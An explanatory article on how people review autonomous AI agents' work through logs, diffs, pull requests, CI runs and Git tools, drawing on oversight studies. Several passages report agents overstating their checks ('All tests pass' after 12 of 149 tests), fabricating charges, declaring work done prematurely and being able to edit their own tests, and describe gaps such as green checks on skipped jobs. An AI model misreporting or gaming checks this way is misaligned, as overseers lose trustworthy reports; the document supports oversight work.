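# How people review the work of autonomous AI agents: logs, commits, pull requests and test runs

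## What does an autonomous agent leave behind for a reviewer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools (running commands, editing files, browsing the web) and reading the results. The programmer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, puts it more briefly: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People now give agents tasks that take hours or days and let them work unsupervised. A reviewer then has to judge whether the work is right, usually without having watched it or having time to redo it. The reviewer can use only the records: a log of what the agent did, the files it changed, its own summary and the results of automatic tests. Software has the most developed set of such records and is the subject of most research on reviewing agents, so the basic terms come from there.

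### The agent loop and its log

A language model only produces text, and the program around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into action. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the conversation opens with instructions, normally hidden from the user, that list the tools and the format for requesting one. When the model writes a request in that format, the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes its next reply.

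*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either requests a tool call, which continues the loop, or writes a message to the user, which ends it. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that message. The message may be a single line about a file the agent added, and Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent wrote or edited on the user's machine.

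The full step-by-step record of a run is its log. Research papers also use the words trajectory, trace and transcript. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as a sequence:

⟨ u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), (m₂, c₂, o₂), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final ⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request. Each of the k rounds that follow has three parts. In the message m, the agent writes what it intends or assumes. The tool call c is the full command it issues. The observation o is whatever the tool returns, such as the contents of a file, an error or a list of test results. The closing message, m_final, sums up what the agent built and how it checked it. The order of the rounds is also informative, because a failed test followed by an edit and a passing test records a mistake and its repair, and the finished code may show neither.

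Even a full log has gaps. Many models generate reasoning before they reply, and Codex stores this text in encrypted form beside a short summary, according to Bolin. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex also replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the agent continues from that list. A reviewer can therefore follow the commands of a long run without seeing exactly the text the model was working from when it chose them.

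### Commits, pull requests and test runs

Before autonomous agents existed, programmers devised commits, pull requests and test runs to keep track of one another's work. Each is an artifact, meaning a separate, bounded record that a reviewer can check without opening the agent's log.

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder in which a program, nearly always Git, tracks changes. Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* defines a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes to one or more files, with a message that describes them and a named author. The lines a commit adds and removes are its diff. Anyone with access to the repository can later inspect a commit or undo it. Willison warns that the commit history is better understood as "a deliberately authored story" than as a permanent record of what happened, because Git includes tools for rewriting it and agents are good at using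 them.

New work usually starts on a branch, a parallel version of the project where experiments don't affect the shared version. To add the work to the shared version, its author opens a pull request, a proposal that other people can discuss before they accept, or "merge", it. *About pull requests*, from GitHub, the most popular site for hosting code, lists what a pull request contains: a description and discussion, the commits, the results of automatic checks, and the diff, on which reviewers can comment line by line. A box at the end shows whether anything still prevents a merge.

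Automatic tests are short programs that run part of a project on a known input and compare the outcome with the expected one. A test run executes these tests and records which passed and which failed. Code can pass on the computer where it was written and fail on others, and a continuous integration (CI) service guards against that. As Fowler describes in *Continuous Integration* (2024), the service detects a new commit, copies the changed code to a separate machine, builds the project and runs the tests there. It is named after the practice it supports, in which everyone on a team merges their work at least once a day.

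### Where code review came from

Code review, in which somebody other than the author examines a change, began as a formal meeting. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described IBM's method. A moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester went through every branch of the logic in sessions of at most two hours, noting errors to be fixed later. One inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. At the insurer Aetna, inspections caught 82% of the errors found in a new program from its design through its first six months of use. The meetings were too cumbersome to be adopted everywhere, and lighter methods replaced them. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft in 2012, found reviewers reading each change in a software tool and commenting beside the lines,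 often at different times from the author. According to *Modern Code Review*, a study of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, this form has become the norm in companies and open-source projects. It also serves more purposes than Fagan's inspections did. Finding defects was the main motive for 44% of the Microsoft programmers, but only 14% of the 570 comments classified in the study concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Twice as many proposed improvements such as more readable code. Programmers also valued review because it spreads knowledge of the code, keeps the team aware of changes and ensures that more than one person can maintain each part. These purposes matter more when an agent writes the code, because no colleague has learned the code by writing it.

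### One bug fix and its records

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of €50 or more, but a customer whose order comes to exactly €50 pays €4.90. A programmer, Ana Ruiz, asks an agent to fix this and to add a test. That request is u₀. The log then runs to four rounds:

| Round | Message (m) | Tool call (c) | Result (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll find where the code applies the threshold. | Search the project for `total > 50` | Two matches: `cart.py`, line 18, and `invoice.py`, line 41 |
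| 2 | The comparison in the cart should include 50. | Edit `cart.py`, line 18 | File saved |
| 3 | Now a test for an order of exactly €50. | Add a test to `test_cart.py` | File saved |
| 4 | Running the tests. | Run `test_cart.py` | 12 passed |

In its final message the agent writes that orders of €50 or more now ship free, that it added a test, and that all tests pass.

The diff is short. A minus sign marks a line that the change removes, a plus sign a line that it adds, and `>=` means "greater than or equal to":

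```
cart.py
  def shipping(total):
-     if total > 50:
+     if total >= 50:
          return 0
      return 4.90

test_cart.py
+ def test_free_shipping_at_50():
+     assert shipping(50) == 0
```

The commit message follows the pattern that GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) sets out for Copilot, GitHub's own coding agent. The agent is the author, the person who set the task is the co-author, and a line at the end links to the log:

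```
Fix free shipping at exactly €50

Include the threshold itself in the comparison.

Co-authored-by: Ana Ruiz
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the log of this run)
```

The agent opens a pull request with this description: "Customers now get free shipping on every order of €50 or more. Includes a new test. All tests pass." A few minutes later, the CI service attaches a report showing that the build succeeded, 148 tests passed, none failed and 1 was skipped.

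The fix is incomplete, although all of this looks good. The search in round 1 found two places that compare the total with 50, and the agent changed only one. The invoice still adds €4.90 to an order of exactly €50, so the customer sees free shipping in the cart and a charge on the bill. The diff doesn't show this because it leaves out unchanged files. CI passed because no test covers an invoice for that amount. Only the log shows that the agent had found the second place, although a reviewer who knew the shop's code might have thought of the invoice or run the same search.

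### Process, product and claims

The log in this example records the steps the agent took and their order. The diff records what the project will contain after a merge. The commit message, the pull request description and the final message are self-reports, which record the agent's claims. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI company Anthropic, uses a flight booking to illustrate how an agent's claim can differ from the actual result. An agent may end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

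The log also contains claims, because the agent writes a message in every round. Luo and colleagues recommend comparing these messages with the tool results to find assumptions the agent never tested and claims that go further than its checks. For example, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had run only 12 of the shop's 149 tests. The CI run later found no failures among the rest, but the agent couldn't have known that at the time.

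A reviewer also needs to know whether a record came from the agent or from its environment, meaning the computers and services the agent works with.

| Record | What it records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the log | Claims about the process | Agent |
| Tool calls and results | Process | Agent issues the calls, environment returns the results |
| Diff | Product | Agent writes the code, Git works out the difference |
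| Commit message, pull request description | Claims about the product | Agent |
| CI report | How the product behaves under the tests | Separate machine |

Records produced by the environment, such as CI results, are better evidence than an agent's own description of its work. An agent that misjudges its work can describe it falsely without meaning to, but a false description doesn't change the number of failures on a CI machine. These records are evidence only of what was checked, though, and the agent often helps choose what to check. The "12 passed" result was true, but the command that produced it covered only a small part of the project.

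Where a test runs matters too. According to GitHub's guide to the agent's logs, Copilot runs tests in its own development environment before it submits its code. The results are real, but the agent may have altered that environment while working in it, whereas a CI service builds from the commit on another machine. The agent can still influence the CI results through the tests themselves. Fowler judges a set of tests by imagining an imp that can damage the product's code but cannot touch the tests. If the tests are good, at least one should fail whatever the imp breaks. An agent can usually edit both the code and the tests, and in the shop example it wrote the only test relevant to its own fix.

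A pull request can show a green mark even if its tests did not run. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job appears as "Success", and anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any check. GitHub keeps the details of checks for 400 days, then archives them and deletes them ten days later, so a later audit may find the commit but not its test results. GitHub places additional restrictions on its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's page on the agent's risks, Copilot can push code to only one branch and cannot approve or merge its own pull request. By default, GitHub's automated workflows do not run on Copilot's code until a person with write access has reviewed it and approved the run. GitHub also signs Copilot's commits, which gives a reviewer reason to believe that Copilot made them and that nobody has altered them since.

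In the shop example, the clue was in one line of a four-round log, and a careful person could have read the whole log in a minute. Real runs can have hundreds of rounds. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests written with AI now arrive faster than people can review them. Reviewers with limited time therefore have to decide which of these records to look at and what they can conclude from them.

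## Why is an agent's full log costly to read, and what do readers miss?

A log's size gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to read. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.75 words. The estimates below also assume 6 characters per word, including the space, and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, an ordinary pace for prose.

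The longest log in this comparison comes from a research project. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent had to write a finished paper on a machine-learning question it was given. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, or about 9.75 million words. At 240 words a minute, one person checking the paper would need roughly 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work, to read the whole log.

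Coding runs are shorter, but still too long to read routinely. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) measured 3,973 logs of agents fixing software bugs. The average log had 35,664 lines and 3,047,249 characters, including formatting, or about 508,000 words. Agents that search for information leave smaller logs. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens.

| Run | Size of log | Reading time |
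|---|---|---|
| Failed search run, average | 65,100 tokens | 3.4 hours |
| Coding run, average | 3 million characters | 35 hours |
| Coding run, average of the longest collection | Over 10 million characters | Over 115 hours |
| Research run with sub-agents | 13 million tokens | 680 hours |

Some of this text is padding. The coding corpus includes two sets of 500 runs in which Claude 4 worked on the same bugs in different harnesses. The logs averaged 144,587 lines in one harness and 2,004 in the other, although the shorter logs contained more distinct actions. A reader can skip repeated file listings and formatting, but code and error messages take longer to read than prose, and the estimates don't include time to work out whether a step was right.

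### How long reviewers take

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave three experts the logs of 184 failed runs and asked which agent and which step had caused each failure. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this dataset, called Who&When, or a combined 27 minutes or so per log. The logs were short, with a median length of ten steps according to *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

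In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set out to find every error in each of 148 logs, and their annotators found an average of 5.68 per log. *MAADBench* (2026) puts the total effort at about 115 minutes per log: 35 for the main annotator and 20 for each of four rounds of checking. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through 8,400 words in 35 minutes. But these logs take up a large part of a language model's maximum input, and some exceed it, so even at 35 minutes per log the annotators must have skipped most of the text.

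Reviewers need less time when the question is narrower. The annotators of *Counsel* (2026), who only had to confirm or reject errors that a language model had already flagged, needed 20 to 30 minutes per log. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked 850 pairings of an instruction with a screen recording in 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. They only had to decide whether the recording satisfied the instruction, and the recordings showed people at work, whose actions may be easier to follow than an agent's. More thorough labelling takes longer. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators read every screenshot, message and action in each run, with senior reviewers settling disagreements. This took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 logs of at most 100 steps, or 47 minutes per log. *OSReward* also found that failed runs were markedly longer than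 successful ones, so the logs with the most to find take the longest to read.

Organisations that test AI models have thousands of logs to review at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 logs from cybersecurity tests, many of them as long as a novel. At 35 minutes per log, one person would need about two working years to read them all once. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs for cheating, it judged that reviewing them all by hand was infeasible and used language models to help.

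### Why skimming saves little

When there are too many logs to read, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some in full, only the start and end of others, and a few turns on either side of an interesting moment. Sampling like this suits questions about a whole collection, such as how often agents refuse a task. It is less useful for deciding whether one particular result is right, because an error and its visible consequences are often far apart in the log.

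For *LongRCA Bench*, annotators marked the root error in each of 1,140 failed runs, meaning the earliest step that introduced a decisive mistake the agent never repaired. The median root error came 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28.4% of the logs more than 100 steps followed it. The software-repair logs averaged 287 steps, of which about 215 came after the root error. Someone who read only the request and the last fifty steps of such a log would often see the consequences of the error but not the error itself.

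The later steps can even make the result look more trustworthy. In one of these runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. It then checked the budget repeatedly and corrected a separate arithmetic mistake, but left the hotel cost wrong. A reader who saw the correction might reasonably conclude that the agent had checked the figures carefully.

Errors of judgement are especially hard to spot because they produce no error message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 619 failed runs of agents that operate desktop software. Mistakes in planning, reading the screen or deciding when to stop went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the last step. In one run, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. Each screen over the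 next 50 steps looked plausible, but by the end of them the invented figures were in both a saved memo and a draft social media post.

The work also takes expertise. For Who&When, when an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, the annotator had to visit the same pages to learn whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts still marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. In *LongRCA Bench*, the annotators were master's and doctoral students in computer science. Two annotators working on the same log named the same root step 40.3% of the time and chose steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time.

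Other teams report much better agreement. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators reviewed each failed coding run and reached a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But the dataset had over 63,000 steps, and the team considered labelling by hand alone "prohibitively expensive", so both annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more alike. The students in *LongRCA Bench*, by contrast, received only factual summaries, with no suggestion of where the error lay. Hu and colleagues also report high agreement, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. The low figure is therefore not universal, but it is a reason to treat a single reader's account of where a long run went wrong with some caution.

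A main agent can start sub-agents to do part of the work, and each keeps its own log, so there is much more text to read. The main agent in the 13-million-token research run deployed sub-agents 79 times, and they produced 89% of the tokens. The main agent's share alone would take about 75 hours to read, and someone who read only that would miss most of the work of writing and reviewing the paper, which the main agent had delegated. The sessions also passed material to one another through shared files. Pilditch and colleagues counted 922 links, across 131 sessions, in which one session opened a file that another had written. A reader tracing a wrong number in the paper might have to follow it through several of these logs.

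### Four pressures on what evaluators can infer

Pilditch (UK AI Security Institute) and colleagues use the term "observability envelope" for what an evaluator can reliably see in a run or infer from it. This includes what the agent can do, how dependably it does it, how it fails and what tendencies it shows. The envelope depends on the log, the harness, the methods of analysis and the people who interpret the evidence. Pilditch and colleagues describe four pressures that narrow it as runs grow longer.

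A final score doesn't show what happened during the run, including abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy detector in 30%. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have mistaken these failures for a lack of ability.

Human attention is another constraint, because reviewing takes subject knowledge and requires connecting events that are far apart in a log. Reviewers don't get more hours when agents produce more text or new models come out faster.

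Evaluators also lack statistical power, because long runs are expensive and they can afford to repeat them only a few times. A striking episode in one log may therefore be due to chance.

Finally, readers often can't tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to its set-up, including the harness, tools and permissions. The agent in the research run spent about 2.2 million tokens on engineering unrelated to the research, much of it sorting out permissions. Readers can't determine from its log whether the same model would have done better science if the permissions had been in place from the start.

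Reading the log more carefully can make a run easier to understand, if there are enough people to do it. It can't make up for too few runs, and separating the model's effects from those of its set-up takes more runs under changed conditions. A programmer reviewing a single bug fix has an easier task than an evaluator, because the programmer only has to judge whether that fix is right, but both have a long log to read and limited attention.

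### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues), published by Microsoft Research in February 2026, reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors. Each study recruited 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its interface shows a plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

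In a formative study of how people check such an agent with the standard interface, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The table shows how many attempts ended in a wrong result, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | An extra item that the participant had ordered was missing |
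| List all tuna appetizers on a recipe site, with links | 5 of 10 | In most cases, the agent did not scroll to the site's appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

These are joint failures of the agent and the participant, who could have stepped in. The pizza order shows how easily a participant can miss one. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

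In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption: Magentic-UI asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Watching live can catch things that a later reader misses. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that people do watch agents as they work, and also set limits beforehand and plan together with the agent. But the Microsoft participants wanted to do other things while the agent ran, which rules out constant watching.

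Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if something seemed odd. Even when they noticed a warning sign, they did not always check it. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also changed their standards as they worked. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was probably good enough.

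Participants had complained that the log was long and repetitive, so the researchers next compared three shorter displays:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links from its claims to the relevant screenshots.
- The specification display had a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet and a list of assumptions that the agent had made.

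Twelve people, eight of them from the formative study, judged whether the results of finished runs were correct. They could open the full log at any time. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong results and one with a correct one.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on correct results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
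| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification display did best but took longest, and participants turned to the full log more often when using it. The percentages rest on small numbers, which for wrong results were 9, 12 and 15 good verdicts out of 23. Because the tasks differed, some of the gap may come from easier tasks. On average, participants liked the full log least, yet they ranked it as the best support for checking.

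For a controlled study, the researchers built the specification into the log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Completed requirements were marked with a green check mark, unknown ones with a yellow question mark and contradicted ones with a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the standard display and four with the new one, with a soft limit of five minutes per task. Half of the results were wrong. The study reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

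| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all tasks | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

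People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display. Accuracy hardly changed, at 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the standard display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display. The gain came entirely from the correct results, of which participants rejected two with the standard display and none with the new one. People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, and this is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, though only barely.

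### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote of an incorrect answer, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". They were judging the plan, but many of the errors were in how the agent carried out a single step. For example, an agent looking for tuna recipes might sensibly choose a recipe site but then fail to scroll down. Participants were least accurate on wrong results with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently and the details least. Judging the plan did help them find some real errors, when the agent's route differed from the one they would have taken.

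Visible evidence had a similar effect. Some participants trusted a result because the display offered a source for everything they could think of, although they had not opened all the screenshots. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. The check marks in the controlled study may have added to the problem, because they looked like an independent check although the researchers had created them from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported a requirement as complete, a green mark appeared beside it.

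Twelve people per study are too few to establish how often reviewers miss errors. The participants also worked for the same kind of employer and tested a single agent, mostly on questions with one accepted answer. The researchers prepared the new displays by hand, and software that generates them would make its own mistakes. Participants in the controlled study could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors. The studies are more useful as close descriptions of how people miss errors, and the gap between confidence and accuracy deserves a larger test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers, has a suitable design for one because it records how thorough participants believe they were, what they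 did to check the work, and whether they fixed a planted defect.

### What the log leaves out

Even a reader with unlimited time can find only what the harness recorded. A log lists the agent's actions, so it has no entry for a step the agent should have taken but didn't. In the online shop example, the overlooked invoice appeared in the log only because the agent's search happened to list it. If the agent had searched only the cart file, nothing in the log would have pointed to the invoice. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted and what it had looked for without success. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. A list of requirements helps because readers can see an unmet requirement even when the log has no entry for it.

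Logs can also omit events. Pilditch and colleagues could not establish the purpose of 558 of the 922 file links in the research run. They suggest that harnesses also record the results of each read, the version of the file and what each sub-agent returned.

Logs often omit the agent's reasoning as well. Codex encrypts its reasoning, and Dubois and colleagues note that access to reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. This limits what a reader can conclude when something doesn't appear in the log. When a language model labelled the 580 outputs of the main agent in the research run, it classed only two as forming hypotheses. The agent may have had few ideas of its own, but the labels could also have missed some because they allowed only one main activity per output, and the agent may have done scientific reasoning that never appeared in the log.

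In long runs, harnesses such as Codex also condense the agent's history. The harness in the research run did so eight times. Hu and colleagues tested desktop agents that could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. To find out how this limit affects recovery, they restarted six models at different numbers of steps after an error, with no hint that anything was wrong. At 20 steps, the best model still completed 18.2% of the tasks. At 25 steps, when the agent could no longer see the screenshot of the error, none of the models completed any.

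A person reading the full log therefore sees more than the agent did. An action that looks careless at step 60 may have happened because the agent had lost information by step 40, and a plain list of steps doesn't show whether it had.

The reasons an agent gives may also differ from what produced its choice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models' explanations can be unfaithful in this way. The amount of written reasoning doesn't show how complicated a command is. In the coding logs, Jyu and colleagues found complicated commands after shallow thoughts and long deliberation before trivial commands.

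Reviewers can still check an agent's statements about its actions against tool records, as Luo and colleagues recommend. In one *TRAIL* log, the agent announced that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but the code it ran only printed the task on the screen. The log has no similar record to check an agent's stated reasons against, so reviewers can use those reasons only as hints about where to look.

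## What can a reviewer do with a commit or a pull request that a log does not allow?

When Google (2025) introduced Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents, it advised users to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". It said that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Agents in Antigravity therefore produce task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings as they work. Users can comment on any of these without stopping the agent, and Google expected them to be able to verify the agent's logic "at a glance".

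The first half of the advice is reasonable because logs take so long to read. Whether the second half works depends on the artifact. In the online shop example, the agent fixed free shipping in the cart but not on the invoice. A screenshot of the cart would show free shipping on a €50 order, and a task list would have a tick beside "fix the comparison". Both would be accurate, but the customer would still pay €4.90 for shipping. Plans and task lists are the agent's self-reports. A screenshot comes from the environment, but the agent usually chooses which page to capture.

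A commit stores the state of a project's files, so a reviewer can run that state, compare it with another, undo it or refuse to merge it. A reviewer can't do this with a screenshot or with a log, which only describes how the agent reached that state.

### Objections from Antigravity's users

Some users felt that Antigravity showed them too little. Gergely (2026) reports in *Antigravity 2.0 takes ‘IDE’ out of its new IDE* that in May 2026 Google split the product into Antigravity 2.0, which centres on conversations with agents, and Antigravity IDE, which keeps the code editor. On Google's forum, one user complained in *From IDE to Black Box* that the agent could change several files, install outside code and restructure a project with no clear way for users to review any of it. The user asked for clearer diffs, visible reasoning and a view of the terminal commands. Another objected in *Antigravity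 2.0 breaks core developer tools* that the agent "changes things without enough transparency". A third, in *Antigravity 2.0 removed the integrated IDE workflow*, missed the terminal and source control, and found it scary to leave an entire codebase to a chat interface.

Three forum posts aren't enough to show how common these complaints are, and Google still offers the version with the editor and recommends it for developers. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. According to VentureBeat, the Antigravity team thought that neither complete transparency nor bare code builds trust. The users who complained mostly wanted to see the changes and the commands, which Google's examples of artifacts leave out, and they weren't asking to read every tool call.

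The changes an agent shows on screen may also differ from those on disk. In *Antigravity bug*, a user reported that the program displayed a diff of seven files, including two new ones of 120 and 43 lines, and announced success although it had written nothing. This is one person's account, but a commit would have settled the matter quickly, because anyone can check whether Git lists it and open the files stored in it.

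### What version control adds

Git produces a diff by comparing two saved states of a project, so the diff contains only the net change. Suppose the shop's agent had first moved the €50 threshold into a settings file, found that this broke six tests, and undone the change. The log would include the edits, the failures and the reversal, but the diff would still be one changed line and a new test. The reviewer has much less to read, but the diff doesn't show that the agent tried another approach or why it failed, so a programmer who later has the same idea may repeat the mistake.

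The reviewer can also choose which versions of the code to compare. A diff can show everything that changed since the run began, only what changed since yesterday, or only the changes to files that handle payments. Someone reading a log has to work out these changes from the individual edits.

The agent's work stays on a branch until somebody merges it, so the reviewer can first download the branch, run the shop and place a €50 order. If the work is poor, the reviewer can close the pull request, which leaves the shared project unchanged.

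Git can also undo a change after a merge. Its revert command creates a new commit that removes every line the change added and restores every line it removed. If later commits changed the same lines, somebody has to resolve the conflict. Git also keeps a local record, the reflog, that often lets an agent recover work that is not on any permanent branch. Willison's claim that "everything in git can always be undone" is fair for committed work, but Git has no earlier version of a file that was never saved to it.

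Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file, with the author and date. A year from now, a programmer who wonders why the shop compares totals with `>=` can use it to find the commit "Fix free shipping at exactly €50" and follow the link to the log of the agent's four-round run, without searching a year of logs. Blame is less helpful after somebody reformats the file, because it then shows the reformatting commit for every line that commit changed.

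On sites such as GitHub, a project's owners can also set rules that block a merge until certain tests pass or a named person approves. These rules can stop a faulty change before it is merged, as long as the agent lacks permission to edit the rules, whereas a reader who finds an error in a log can only object after the agent has acted.

A reviewer can also use commits to check the order of changes. For bug fixes, Anthropic's training material recommends that the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug, confirm that it fails for the expected reason, and commit it. The agent should then fix the code without editing the test. The reviewer can run the test on both commits to confirm that it fails before the fix and passes afterward, and can read the diff between them to see whether the agent changed the test. Neither check shows whether the test covers the right behaviour.

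### Finding a faulty commit by halving

Suppose the shop calculated sales tax correctly on 1 March and wrongly on 1 April, and that programmers and agents made 1,024 commits in between. Git's bisect command uses binary search to find the commit that introduced the fault. The user supplies a commit that works, a later one that doesn't, and a test for the fault. Git then tests a commit in the middle of the range. If the test passes, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault came with that commit or an earlier one, so each test rules out half of the remaining commits.

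If commit 700 is to blame, the search goes like this:

| Test | Commit tested | Result | Commits still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Pass | 513 to 1,024 (512 commits) |
| 2 | 768 | Fail | 513 to 768 (256) |
| 3 | 640 | Pass | 641 to 768 (128) |
| 4 | 704 | Fail | 641 to 704 (64) |
| 5 | 672 | Pass | 673 to 704 (32) |
| 6 | 688 | Pass | 689 to 704 (16) |
| 7 | 696 | Pass | 697 to 704 (8) |
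| 8 | 700 | Fail | 697 to 700 (4) |
| 9 | 698 | Pass | 699 and 700 (2) |
| 10 | 699 | Pass | 700 (1) |

Ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, n commits need about log₂ n tests, so a million commits need 20. If it takes five minutes to build and test one version of the shop, the search takes 50 minutes. Testing the commits one after another could take 85 hours.

A computer can restore each version and run it, so nobody has to judge where the error probably lies. Readers of logs have to make that judgment themselves, and the annotators of *LongRCA Bench* often disagreed about where a run had gone wrong. The search only works if somebody has noticed the fault and can express it as a test. Willison considers writing a test that Git can run the main inconvenience, and recommends leaving that to an agent.

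The search also depends on the quality of the history. Every commit before the faulty one should pass the test, and every commit from it onward should fail. If the test gives random results, one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. A commit that doesn't build can't be tested. Git can skip it and try a nearby commit, but if the commits around the faulty one don't build either, the search ends with a list of commits that might be at fault. The search also identifies a commit and not a line, so the cause is probably easy to see if commit 700 changed five lines, but if it changed 50,000, the reviewer still has most of the work to do.

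### How a harness makes long runs leave commits

An agent on a long run has to be set up to make small commits that build, and Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how the company did this. A large project exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once, so the agent works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the one before. When Anthropic asked Claude to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a brief request, two problems kept coming up. The agent tried to build everything at once, reached the text limit in the middle of a feature and left the next session to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see how much already worked and declare the job done.

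Anthropic therefore gave the first session a different task, which was to prepare records for all the others:

- a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and a field initially marked as failing
- a progress file in which every session notes what it did
- a first commit that shows which files the session added
- a script that starts the application

Each later session reads the progress file and the recent commits, starts the application and checks that the basic functions still work. The agent then picks one unfinished feature, builds it and tries it out in a browser (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*). If it works, the agent commits the code and marks the feature as passing. If a change goes wrong, the agent can use Git to return to a working version.

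Anthropic designed these records for the agent's next session. An agent starting a new session is in the same position as a human reviewer, because it hasn't seen the earlier work and can't read all of it. A project with 200 features would leave roughly 200 commits, each covering one feature and made when the application seemed to work. A reviewer could use binary search to find the commit that introduced a bug in about eight tests.

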